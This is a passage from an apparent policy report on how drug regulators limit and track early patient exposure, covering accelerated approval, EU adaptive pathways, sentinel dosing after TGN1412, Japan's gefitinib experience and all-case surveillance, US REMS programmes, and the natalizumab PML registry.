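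A completed trial may also leave open whether a drug lengthens or improves patients' lives. For 23 of the 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial used another surrogate as its main measure. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) looked at 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Only 34 showed a significant effect on overall survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement.

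The same study found that drugs with a survival benefit went from accelerated to full approval in a median of 2.15 years, against 3.7 years for the rest. Some of this gap has an innocent explanation, since investigators can finish a trial sooner when the effect is large. For patients, however, it means that drugs with less impressive results typically stayed on provisional licences longer.

European sources disagree about how well companies have met their obligations. *Payers' Views of the Changes Arising through the Possible Adoption* (Ermisch, Bucsics and colleagues, 2016), which gives the perspective of the insurers and public bodies that pay for medicines, cites a 2015 review which found that companies typically met their obligations late and often incompletely, if at all. EMA's workshop report describes compliance as good. Both could be roughly true, since a study finished two years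 late still counts as done. But when a harm is delayed, those two years matter because use of the drug keeps growing.

Ermisch and colleagues also report how Prescrire, an independent French drug journal, rated 22 medicines that had received conditional authorisation in the EU. It found that 18 percent offered an advantage and another 18 percent were possibly helpful. It considered 27 percent unacceptable, often because they had no evident benefit and at least some potential for harm, and reserved judgment on 28 percent for lack of data. Prescrire is a strict judge and opposes faster licensing, so its ratings are probably harsher than most, and the share it could not rate may be more informative.

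### Adaptive licensing

None of these routes is designed to start with a small number of patients and add more as the evidence grows, which adaptive licensing was an attempt to do. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), by Hans-Georg Eichler of EMA and colleagues, criticised ordinary licensing for turning an experimental treatment into a supposedly fully vetted one on a single day. It defined adaptive licensing as "a prospectively planned, flexible approach to regulation of drugs and biologics". Companies would gather evidence in rounds, and after each round the regulator would evaluate it and adjust the licence. The aim was to balance early access against patients' need for good information about benefits and harms.

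*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) describes how a drug would be licensed in stages. The company, the regulator and the bodies that will pay for the drug agree on a plan before the main trials start. The first licence covers a small, well-defined group, usually people with a serious disease and no good treatment, and may be based on fairly small studies. The company then tests the drug in other groups while doctors record what happens to the patients already taking it. At agreed points, the regulator widens, narrows or withdraws the licence.

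Companies normally seek the broadest licence they can get and look at subgroups afterwards, often to set their drug apart from a competitor's.

Ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, comes close to the adaptive pattern. It acts on a protein whose gene has more than 1,900 known mutations, and the drug's effect may depend on which ones a patient has. Randomised trials are feasible in only a few of the patient groups defined by these mutations, so European regulators agreed on a plan that allows other evidence for some groups. This includes crossover studies, in which each patient takes the drug and the comparison in turn, and series of individual cases with no control group.

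In the 2015 paper, Eichler and colleagues also argue that early access matters for slow diseases as well as fast ones, because in any progressive disease some patients reach the stage each year at which treatment can no longer help. If a drug arrives a year late, one year's worth of patients miss out, whether the disease takes six months or 20 years to run its course. This qualifies the previous section's point that a cap does less harm when patients can wait, since even in a slow disease, where most patients can wait a year, some are too close to the point where treatment stops helping.

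### Would fewer people be harmed?

The 2015 paper claims that adaptive licensing would harm fewer patients than the current system, even though regulators would have less data at the start. This claim depends on the distinction between inherent and realised risk. Inherent risk is the chance that a drug harms a given patient in a given setting, which no licensing system can change. Realised risk is the number of people the drug harms, which depends on how many take it before someone notices the harm.

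In *Adaptive Licensing*, slides for a talk at the European Medicines Agency, Eichler (2012) wrote that after a drug receives an ordinary licence, the number of patients taking it grows quickly and their experience adds nothing to the evidence. Under an adaptive licence, restrictions would slow that growth, and researchers would learn from each patient.

The model in the previous section supports the first half of this. If a harm takes 24 months to appear, slowing growth so that use doubles every 12 months instead of every six cuts the total harmed from 48 to 12.

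Eichler and colleagues support the second half by comparing past cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, there were around 10,000 cases of limb defects in babies before doctors connected them with thalidomide, a sedative their mothers took during pregnancy. In 2005, it took three cases to link natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a rare brain infection. Investigations into Pandemrix, a vaccine used in the 2009 influenza pandemic, began after Sweden's regulator received six reports of narcolepsy.

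These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. They count only the cases known when someone recognised the problem, which leaves out committed harm. In the earlier example, three cases were visible at that point, but the drug would go on to harm 48 people. The three harms being compared were also rare and striking, and the paper concedes that regulators are still poor at detecting a small increase in a common problem, such as heart attacks in people with diabetes. Natalizumab and Pandemrix did not come to market under adaptive licences, so the faster recognition shows the value of better monitoring rather than of limiting early use.

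But if regulators license drugs earlier, more ineffective or unsafe ones will get through. Ermisch and colleagues cite figures from 2007 to 2010 showing that only about half of the drugs that reached phase III, the large trials that normally precede a licence, passed both those trials and the regulator's review. About two thirds of the failures were for lack of efficacy and more than a fifth were for safety. If regulators had licensed all of these drugs after phase II, about 33 in every 100 would have been ineffective and at least ten would have had safety problems serious enough to stop their development.

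Eichler and colleagues would grant early licences only to drugs with unusually promising initial results, and they insist that expected benefits must outweigh expected risks for the first group of patients, as they must for any licence. Selecting on early results will still let some failures through, so whether total harm falls depends on how many more harmful drugs are licensed and how many fewer people each one harms. If earlier licensing admitted four times as many harmful drugs, the number of people harmed by each would have to fall by more than three quarters for total harm to fall. Slowing the growth in use from doubling every six months to doubling every 12 months reduces that number by exactly three quarters, so total harm would stay the same. If the restrictions failed and use still doubled every six months, total harm would be four times as high as under ordinary licensing.

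The claim is plausible, in other words, if someone can actually hold the numbers down.

### The European pilot

EMA began piloting the idea in March 2014. It soon renamed it "adaptive pathways", partly because the plan involved payers as well as regulators, and stressed that this was a way of using existing licences, not a new kind of licence. EMA's 2016 announcement of the results, *Adaptive pathways*, reports that companies submitted 62 drugs in development, of which the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six of those went on to formal advice from EMA together with health technology assessment bodies, which judge whether a drug is worth its price, and one to scientific advice from EMA alone.

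EMA told most of the companies to follow the traditional route instead. According to Nicotera and colleagues, many had applied too late, because the plan needs to be in place before phase II trials begin. They add that some stakeholders came to see the scheme as a last resort for drugs that might not get an ordinary licence, and that some applications fitted that description.

Critics soon called the pilot a failure. Prescrire (2016) published a joint statement in which three groups that campaign for stricter drug evaluation quote at length from EMA's *Final report on the adaptive pathways pilot* (2016). Most of the companies' plans for collecting data after licensing were vague about its purpose. They gave too little detail on how to refine the drug's safety profile, and even less on how to confirm that it worked. The agency also withheld the names of the products and the details of the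 discussions as commercially sensitive, so outsiders had little information about the pilot.

The pilot's stated purpose was to explore how the idea would work in practice, so "failure" seems too strong. EMA concluded that the approach could bring regulators, health technology assessment bodies, healthcare professionals and patients together to agree on a plan for gathering data. Turning down most applicants is also what a careful agency should do. But the vagueness about follow-up is a serious finding, because the argument for starting with less evidence depends on gathering more later. The pilot also ended at the advice stage, so it produced no data on patients and could not show whether realised risk falls. In *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*, Palm, Phares and Hirsch (2025) look back on the project for the consortium that developed the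 idea. They credit the project with leading to the pilot, and acknowledge that they had no framework for measuring the collective impact of their work.

### The dispute over follow-up, withdrawal and cost

Much of the argument was about the data that would replace large trials. Supporters wanted to use records from ordinary care more, such as patient registries. Their example at EMA's workshop was Soliris, a drug for a rare blood disease. In 2015 the EU extended its licence to patients who had never needed a transfusion, based on registry data. EMA judged that a randomised trial with an untreated group would have been inappropriate because the drug was already known to work.

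Beate Wieseler of IQWiG, the German body that assesses new treatments, replied that uncertain data cannot resolve uncertainty about whether a treatment works. Ermisch and colleagues dispute even the premise that small patient groups rule out randomised trials. They note that companies develop drugs for a world market and that randomised trials have succeeded in rare diseases.

The critics seem to be right about benefit in most cases, and EMA's own staff agreed that randomised trials were preferable wherever possible. The supporters have a better case on late harms, because no one will run a ten-year randomised trial of every new drug, and long-term patient registries may be the only realistic source of evidence.

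Licensing a drug early can also make the later trials harder to run, because patients who can get it from their doctor may well refuse to join a trial in which they might receive something else. Ermisch and colleagues raise this objection, but Eichler had already listed it as an obstacle in 2012. The FDA can now partly address the problem by requiring companies to start the trial before the drug is licensed.

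The two sides were closer on withdrawal than the tone of the debate suggested. The payers reported that doctors and patients protest when regulators remove a drug, whatever the reason, and that it can be even harder to stop paying for a drug than to revoke its licence. Eichler and colleagues concede that removal may be politically difficult. At the workshop, Eichler said that disappointing results were a more likely problem than companies neglecting their duties, and that the system needed an exit strategy for drugs that did worse than expected. Ermisch and colleagues wanted each licence to state the conditions for suspension from the start. Given what happened with Makena and Translarna, this looks like the most useful proposal in the dispute, because it is much easier to agree to remove a drug if a trial fails when the agreement is made before anyone is taking it.

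The payers also objected that health systems could bear much of the cost of collecting data after a drug was licensed, whereas companies pay for the trials beforehand. Health systems would also be buying the drug at a high price before anyone knew whether it worked. The payers objected even more strongly to an early suggestion that patients should be unable to sue over a drug's safety during the initial marketing period. They thought this would let companies sell sooner and leave patients with the risk.

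Supporters answered that payers could protect themselves with managed entry agreements, contracts in which the price or the group of patients covered depends on later results. Ermisch and colleagues replied that such contracts are expensive to run and that some EU countries have no legal basis for them. Payers were divided. Ad Schuurman, who represented them at the workshop, said that a third of them thought nothing new was needed, a third did not know, and a third were thinking seriously about doing things differently.

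### Keeping a small group small

The objection that bears most directly on exposure is that doctors in many countries are largely free to prescribe a drug off-label, to patients outside its licence. If a regulator licenses a drug for 2,000 people with a severe form of a disease, and doctors also give it to 50,000 with a milder form, the first stage is no longer small. The additional patients may have less to gain from the drug, and unless someone records their treatment, no one learns more about the drug from it.

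At the workshop, Francesca Cattarin of BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, asked how restricted medicines would stay restricted in practice, and cited an estimate that doctors prescribe a third of medicines incorrectly. Ermisch and colleagues noted that EMA emphasised the need to control prescribing but left the method very unclear. Payers can refuse to reimburse off-label prescriptions, but some countries have no specific rules that let them enforce this.

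Eichler and colleagues acknowledged that adaptive licensing requires the political will to limit an approved drug to some patients, which runs against established practice in the United States. They thought regulators had only limited tools for this, and looked mainly to payers, who can demand authorisation before treatment, audit prescriptions or restrict which doctors may prescribe. They suggested that the easiest place to start would be diseases that only a few specialist centres treat. The small number of centres would itself limit how many patients receive the drug, so there would be less need for a cap.

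## How is the number of people who receive a new drug limited and tracked?

Regulators control who receives a drug much more tightly at some stages than at others. In the first human trials, investigators decide who gets the drug and when. Once the drug is on sale, a regulator can still require the company to register every patient, or to supply only certified doctors and pharmacies. Several of these rules followed accidents, and they tend to work best against the kind of harm that prompted them.

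### Spacing the first doses

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. Two other volunteers received a placebo. The dose of TGN1412 was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given ten minutes apart.

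The first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. The staff started the eight infusions ten minutes apart, so the last began 70 minutes after the first, and they had little chance to learn from the first volunteer before they reached the last. According to *TGN1412*, a review of the trial by Attarwala (2010), the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the staff gave the final dose. Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

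If the staff had dosed one man and waited two hours, they would probably have stopped before harming the other five. *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports that a UK expert group advised giving the first dose in trials of this type to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else.

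European regulators made sentinel dosing the normal practice in early human trials. Under the EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, investigators should first give the drug to one person in each group, and a placebo to another if the trial includes a placebo. They then observe those participants for a set period and review the results before dosing the rest of the group. Investigators need a clear scientific reason to depart from this procedure.

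The trial plan must also include rules for stopping dosing immediately. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug, or after severe but less dangerous reactions in two people in the same group.

The guideline sets no standard interval. The right length depends on how long the drug stays in the body, how long it acts and how much is still uncertain. *Safety, Tolerability, Pharmacokinetics, and Drug Interaction Potential of SPR741* describes a trial of a drug meant to make antibiotics work better. Two people in the first group received the drug or placebo 48 hours before the other six, and the gap grew to 72 hours when the trial moved on to repeated doses. *A phase 1 trial of lipid-encapsulated mRNA encoding a monoclonal antibody* reports a more cautious schedule for a new kind of treatment for the chikungunya virus, with at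 least seven days between each of the first three people at every dose level.

### What spacing cannot catch

A gap of a few days protects people only from harms that appear within a few days. The guideline gives an example in which investigators decide to raise the dose based on 48 hours of safety data, and a serious event occurs on day seven. The guideline therefore calls for each review to include data from all earlier groups, so that a late event among the first volunteers can still stop the trial. Investigators may extend a review if they find something worrying, but they need a formal amendment to the trial plan to shorten one.

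Harm can also depend on repeated doses. In 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a French trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that raises the level of the body's own cannabis-like substances. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that the death occurred in the repeated-dose part of the trial. EMA wrote the first edition of its guideline after TGN1412 and revised it after this death, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. In the current version, EMA expects sentinel dosing in repeated-dose groups as well.

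Even so, no ordinary gap between patients would have revealed the liver damage from fialuridine, which took 9 to 13 weeks to appear. With 13 weeks between each of the first ten patients, the tenth would have started more than two years after the first. The investigators could have shortened this by treating patients in small batches, but only if they had suspected that they needed to wait that long between batches.

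### Gefitinib in Japan

Spacing ends when a drug goes on sale, and the number of users can then rise quickly. In July 2002 Japan became the first country to approve gefitinib (Iressa), AstraZeneca's tablet for advanced lung cancer. *Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Safety Information No. 212* (2005), a bulletin from Japan's drug regulator, the PMDA, lists a large randomised trial as a condition of the approval. But the authorities did not require AstraZeneca to register the patients who took the drug.

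Three months later the health ministry issued an emergency warning. According to Medwatcher Japan's *Past Issues*, 26 patients had developed interstitial pneumonia, an inflammation of the lung tissue that can be fatal, and 13 of them had died. The Japan Institute of Pharmacovigilance's *The gefitinib story* reports that by the end of January 2003 about 23,500 people in Japan had taken gefitinib, and doctors or others had attributed 183 deaths to it. Both groups campaign on drug safety and were highly critical of the drug.

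In December 2002 a Japanese committee recommended that patients taking gefitinib spend the first three to four weeks of treatment in hospital, which suggests that much of the danger came early. The drug harmed so many people mainly because thousands started taking it within months.

A smaller launch could have revealed the problem quickly. *Emerging ethnic differences in lung cancer therapy* cites a survey of 1,976 consecutive patients at 84 Japanese institutions, in which 3.5 percent developed the lung injury and 1.6 percent died of it. At that death rate, we would expect three deaths among roughly the first 190 patients. An early sign had appeared before approval, when two Japanese patients (2 percent) in the earlier trials developed severe lung injury and no patients from other countries did.

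The deaths would still have been hard to recognize because people with advanced lung cancer often have other lung problems and doctors did not always agree on the diagnosis. BioCentury's *Sifting the Iressa outcomes in Japan* (2003) reports that neither the Japanese committee nor an expert group assembled by AstraZeneca had found a direct link between the drug and the injury. AstraZeneca's experts thought the higher rate in Japan reflected how doctors there diagnosed the disease.

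Estimates of the risk also varied widely with the counting method. *Interstitial lung disease associated with drug therapy* gives a reported rate of about 1.9 percent among 39,000 patients in Japan and about 0.3 percent among a similar number in a compassionate-use programme elsewhere. The survey of consecutive patients found almost twice the reported Japanese rate. When AstraZeneca later had to register every user in Japan, the rate was 5.8 percent, and 2.3 percent of patients died of the injury. Doctors were watching for it by then, which probably explains part of the increase. But voluntary reports had clearly missed many cases, and the experience abroad would have been a poor guide to the risk in Japan.

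### Registering every early patient

Japan calls this kind of count all-case surveillance. The company must collect data on every patient who takes the drug, either for an agreed period or until it has registered a target number. Its sales representatives gather the information from hospitals. Japan first made the practice a condition of approval in 1995, for the cancer drug irinotecan (Nakao, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022, *Postmarketing all-case surveillance trends and contribution to safety measures of drugs approved in Japan*). The authorities did not require it when they later approved gefitinib, but they did require it from the start for erlotinib, a lung cancer drug that works in a similar way, which they approved in 2007.

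The practice then spread. Of 1,871 approvals between September 1999 and December 2019, 277 carried this condition, as did about a third of approvals in 2018. Nakao and colleagues link the growth partly to gefitinib and partly to Japan's efforts to approve new drugs sooner after other countries did. Regulators increasingly accepted drugs that companies had tested mainly abroad, and registering Japanese patients after launch helped make up for how few had been in the trials. About 68 percent of the drugs with this condition relied on foreign trial data, compared with 36 percent of the others.

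All-case surveillance tracks the patients who receive a drug but doesn't limit their number. Doctors who send in the forms can prescribe the drug to anyone its licence covers, and the company stops registering patients once it reaches its target. How well the surveillance detects harms that are slow to appear therefore depends on how long the company follows each patient.

The surveillance has had modest results so far. Japanese regulators re-examine a drug some years after approval, and they had done so for 87 of the 277 drugs. None lost its approval. Regulators had added safety measures for 53 of the 87, but the surveillance had contributed to those measures for only 14. One of the 14 received a new warning on its label, and most of the other changes were small, such as an addition to the list of side effects.

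This may mean that most of the drugs had no serious hidden harm to find. It may also reflect a weakness in the method, because a register with no comparison group cannot easily show that a common illness has become more common. Nakao and colleagues think the surveillance is worthwhile, especially for rare diseases and cancers, but are unsure it justifies the work for hospitals and the cost to companies.

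Japan also requires companies to monitor new drugs intensively for about six months after launch, which has sometimes led to quick action. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs in Japan* gives the example of cabazitaxel, another cancer drug. In the three months after its launch in September 2014, doctors reported 28 severe cases of febrile neutropenia, a fever in someone with too few of the white blood cells that fight infection, and five of the patients died. The label was soon updated to include advice on antibiotics and on drugs that help the white cells recover.

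However, the trials had already shown that this reaction was more common in Japanese patients. The monitoring showed that doctors were not managing a known danger well enough, which is useful to learn but easier to detect than a new danger. Of the 44 cancer drugs analyzed, only one other had its label changed within six months because of the reactions studied.

### Restricted distribution in the United States

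Since 2008 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug whose risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits. The company designs and runs the programme, and the FDA approves it. Many early programmes mainly sent information to doctors or patients. The strictest programmes restrict supply through what the law calls "elements to assure safe use".

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, lists what these restrictions can include. The FDA can require the doctors who prescribe the drug and the pharmacies that dispense it to be certified or specially trained. It can confine the drug to places such as hospitals. It can also require patients to show test results before they receive the drug, undergo regular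 monitoring or join a registry. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to $250,000 per violation.

The FDA can impose these restrictions only on a drug associated with a serious harm, and only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. Each restriction must correspond to a specific serious risk on the drug's label and must not unduly burden patients' access. The FDA may consider potential risks as well as known ones when it decides whether a drug needs a programme. But a restriction meant only to guard against harms that nobody has thought of yet would be hard to justify under this law.

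Most programmes respond to a harm already found. The FDA approved 199 programmes between 2008 and 2011, and it required 125 of them after the drug was on the market, either because of new safety information or because restrictions were already in place. For example, rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug linked to heart attacks, was under the strictest kind of programme by the end of 2011, after more than a decade on sale.

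The FDA has since become more selective about requiring these programmes. *Don't sell out safety*, which argues for keeping them, notes that only 12 of the 107 new medicines approved from 2012 to late 2015 needed one. Most new drugs in the United States therefore reach the market with no such limit on who may prescribe them and no list of who has taken them.

### Thalidomide, isotretinoin and clozapine

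The programmes for the best-known restricted drugs are closely tailored to a particular harm. Thalidomide, for example, causes severe birth defects but effectively treats a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998, under rules that required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take pregnancy tests.

Isotretinoin, an acne drug first sold as Accutane, also causes birth defects, and a similar programme for it has been fully in force since 2006. The programme certifies doctors and pharmacies, requires patients to show that they can use the drug safely, and has the manufacturers keep a registry of pregnancies. Limiting and tracking use is harder than with thalidomide because acne is so common, especially among young people.

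In both cases the drug can harm a baby only if the patient is pregnant during treatment, which a simple test can detect. The programme can therefore prevent much of the harm by requiring pregnancy tests and contraception. These measures would reveal little about a danger to the patient herself, such as a cancer that appeared ten years later.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other medicines. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells called neutrophils, which leaves patients open to fatal infections. Doctors cannot reliably predict who will develop it, so the drug's monitoring programme required them to report each patient's neutrophil count before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. If the count had fallen, they could pause or stop treatment before an infection took hold.

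In November 2024 an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 1 to end these requirements. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) attributes the outcome to a long advocacy campaign. On 24 February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and it formally removed the programme on 13 June.

The FDA (2025) says that severe neutropenia is still a serious risk with clozapine, highest in the first 18 weeks and never zero, and it still recommends regular blood tests. But a review that included 20 years of data from several health systems found that doctors now seem to understand the risk much more widely than they did when the drug was approved in 1989. The FDA decided that the label and a new guide for patients were enough. It also heard from patients and carers that the programme could make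 the drug hard to get.

The FDA could end the clozapine programme because doctors had learned what to look for and when. But if nobody knows what the harm is, doctors cannot learn to manage it, so regulators have to decide whether to lift the restriction based on how many people have been followed, for how long and how carefully.

### Do the programmes work?

The inspector general reviewed the latest company assessments for 49 programmes and the FDA's judgment of each. The FDA found that seven programmes were meeting all their goals.

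| Main component of the programme | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell, or did not say | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on supply or use | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| Communication plan for doctors | 2 | 10 | 7 | 19 |
| Medication guide for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| All programmes | 7 | 21 | 21 | 49 |

The shortfalls may have been less serious than they sound. Programmes most often fell short because patients or doctors did not know enough about the risks. A programme could prevent every injury and still fail on that measure if patients did badly in a survey. The figures also come from the first years of the system, and the FDA has since dropped most of the programmes that only provided information.

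More worrying, nearly half of the assessments (23 of 49) left out information the FDA had asked for. One company did not report how many pharmacies it had barred for breaking the rules, or how much of the drug it had shipped to health care providers compared with what patients had ordered. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the drug was reaching people outside the programme. The FDA could not penalise companies for leaving out information it had only requested. Of the 22 problems it had identified in earlier assessments, 19 were still there the next time.

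The law requires the FDA to evaluate the restrictions on at least one drug every year, but by the end of 2011 it had done this only once, for isotretinoin. Even then, FDA and industry representatives said they lacked data on how widely doctors had used the drug before the programme and could not separate the programme's effect on use from other causes.

Similarly, a registry can show how many women became pregnant despite the isotretinoin rules, but not how many pregnancies the rules prevented. Estimating that number requires the pregnancy rate among similar women who took the drug without the rules. The total could also fall just because fewer women were taking isotretinoin.

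*Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Programs* reports that 51 drugs or drug classes were under restrictions in January 2021, and that there is still little evidence on how much the programmes make drug use safer or improve patients' health.

Restricting a drug adds work for pharmacists. A former hospital pharmacist, testifying to the FDA for NCHR, a US health research group, said that some orders for restricted drugs took an hour or more to process. She might have had more than 300 orders to check in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about a minute and a half for each. She suspected that staff sometimes skipped requirements for lack of time, so a programme that demands too much may protect patients less in practice.

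Patients can also lose treatment altogether. This is serious with clozapine because the people who need it have usually tried other drugs without success, and doctors also use it for patients at risk of suicide. If a pharmacy withholds the drug because a blood result has not arrived, the patient goes without it even if their white cell count has not fallen. The FDA expects access to improve now that the programme has ended, but it is too early to know how many more people will receive the drug or whether more of them will develop severe neutropenia.

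### What would help against an unknown harm

Some parts of these programmes would be useful even if nobody knew what harm to expect. The most basic is a complete list of who has taken the drug and when they started. Researchers can use it to work out how common an illness is among users, instead of guessing from the cases doctors choose to report. The start dates also let them count only people who have been followed for long enough. The changing estimates for gefitinib show how much a full count can matter.

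Someone also has to stay in touch with each patient, including those who have stopped taking the drug. The first person to die from fialuridine died four months after his last dose. Under the clozapine programme, doctors had to report blood counts so that pharmacies could dispense the next supply, which gave them no reason to report on a former patient who fell ill a year later. A follow-up system for unknown harms would need to continue after the last prescription and cover health in general, because doctors cannot detect heart disease from a neutrophil count.

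If pharmacies need authorisation for every supply, a regulator can also stop the drug everywhere on the same day, or require a new test for every user. In the earlier example, one extra year before doctors stopped prescribing quadrupled the number harmed. Central control of supply could remove much of that delay once someone decides to act. It cannot undo committed harm, but a register would let doctors find the people at risk and treat them if a treatment exists.

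These features are expensive, and few drugs have all of them for long enough to reveal a harm that takes years to appear, though the programme for natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, comes fairly close. None of the programmes described here caps the number of patients. A programme that already authorises each patient could fairly easily add a cap, since the company could stop enrolling people at, say, 5,000. The obstacle in the United States is mainly legal. The FDA would have to tie the cap to a specific risk on the label and show that it did not unduly restrict access, and it could hardly point to a specific risk if nobody had yet identified the harm.

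## Have restrictions on exposure caught harms that appeared late?

New safety problems with a drug are usually identified several years after it goes on sale. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. Seventy-one of the drugs, or 32 percent, had at least one of these. Each affected drug's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and for a quarter of these drugs it took six years or more.

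Most of these findings changed how doctors used a drug without ending its sale. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the event rate of other drugs, as one might expect if they were approved on less evidence.

As with the withdrawals discussed earlier, the 4.2 years includes delays in recognizing harms as well as the time the harms took to appear. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a shorter median of 2.2 years for cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, but it also counts additions to the ordinary warnings on a label.

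Hardly any drug has had a formal exposure cap, so the nearest thing to a test is whether it helped to have few early users or to track them closely. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, and Skysona, a gene therapy for a rare brain disease, are both well-documented cases. By contrast, hundreds of thousands of children received Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine, within two years.

### Natalizumab

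Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibres. The drug keeps these cells out of the brain, which prevents damage but also leaves the brain less able to fight infection. The main danger is progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a normally very rare disease that can be fatal. Many people carry the JC virus without symptoms, but in PML it destroys the cells that make the insulation.

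The FDA gave natalizumab accelerated approval in November 2004. According to a later summary by Russell Katz of the FDA's neurology division, the trials had by then involved about 4,000 patients, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more, and nobody had developed PML. By the rule of three, a year without a case among 1,100 people is consistent with a risk as high as 2.7 per 1,000.

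Within weeks of approval, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported two cases, one of them fatal. Both patients were in a long-term trial and had taken the drug for more than two years. Biogen Idec suspended sales and all trial dosing in February 2005. A third case, also fatal, was found in a trial patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, who had received eight doses.

By then about 5,000 people had received natalizumab from their own doctors, and the FDA knew of no PML among them. The agency said two cases were enough to act on because other patients might already have early, undetected PML. This worry about committed harm turned out to be largely unfounded. According to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, studies of people who had already taken the drug found no new cases.

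Later data help to explain why. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives a risk of about 0.06 per 1,000 patients in the first year of treatment, 0.67 in the second, 1.84 in the third and 2.36 in the fourth. The 5,000 had taken the drug for about three months at most. At these rates, fewer than one of them would be expected to develop PML in the first year, but about 25 would if all of them stayed on the drug for four years.

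The suspension prevented nearly all of the harm that these patients faced, because the risk from natalizumab builds up with continued treatment and a patient who stops early mostly avoids it. A suspension could not have done this for the hypothetical drug discussed earlier, because the first dose of that drug determined whether a patient would be harmed.

The timing was fortunate, though. The warning came entirely from people who had started the drug two years before the new users, in a trial that Biogen Idec had kept running. If the company had closed that trial at approval, the first cases would probably have appeared among ordinary patients around 2006 or 2007, after far more people had started the drug.

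### What the natalizumab registry revealed

The FDA let natalizumab back on the market in June 2006 under TOUCH, a restricted distribution programme that allows only accredited centres to give the infusions. *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML* describes a monthly reporting system meant to identify every case of PML, and judges that this system and similar ones elsewhere missed relatively few.

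The FDA also required patients to take natalizumab on its own, because the first two cases in patients with multiple sclerosis were in people also taking another drug, interferon beta. For a while this seemed to work. A later FDA alert reported that about 7,500 Americans had taken natalizumab for more than a year, and about 3,300 for at least 18 months, without a new case in the United States. The number of cases then rose. The first two rows below come from MDedge, a medical news service, and the third from the neuroimaging review.

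| Date | Patients ever treated, worldwide | Confirmed cases of PML | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 82,732 | 102 | 1.2 |
| February 2012 | 99,571 | 212 | 2.1 |
| June 2015 | about 143,000 (implied by the rate) | 566 | 4.0 |

The rate in the last column more than tripled in about four years, at least partly because the average patient had been on the drug for longer. The 2011 figure was much too low as an estimate of the risk for a patient who planned to stay on the drug. The restriction to single-drug treatment addressed the harm as people understood it in 2006, but it did not remove the danger.

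Researchers could work out which patients were at risk because they knew how long patients had been on treatment. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) found three factors that raised the risk of PML: more than two years of treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to the JC virus, which are a sign of past infection. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for patients with all three factors and at most 0.09 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. The antibody finding depended on stored blood samples taken from 54 patients before they developed PML, all of whom tested positive.

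This changed the choice that patients faced. Someone without the antibodies could stay on the drug at very little risk, and someone with them could stop after two years. The registry went on being useful long afterwards. *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes* cites a 2019 analysis of TOUCH data in which patients who received their doses further apart had a lower risk of PML. (The analysis was retrospective, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

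TOUCH did not limit how many people could take natalizumab, and 566 of them had developed PML by mid-2015. At the 2015 rate, a cap of 5,000 patients would have kept that number to about 20. Researchers may have needed tens of thousands of patients to find some of the risk factors, but 5,000 seems enough to have linked PML to JC virus antibodies. At the rates above, 5,000 patients who started together would have produced ten cases in about three years. If about half of all patients carry the antibodies, the chance that all ten would test positive by luck is about one in 1,000.

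A capped launch with stored blood and a suitable antibody test could probably have found the most useful fact about natalizumab after about a dozen cases of PML. Measuring how the three factors combine would have taken many more patients. The cap would also have kept an effective drug from tens of thousands of people with a disabling disease, most of whom would never have developed PML.

### Skysona

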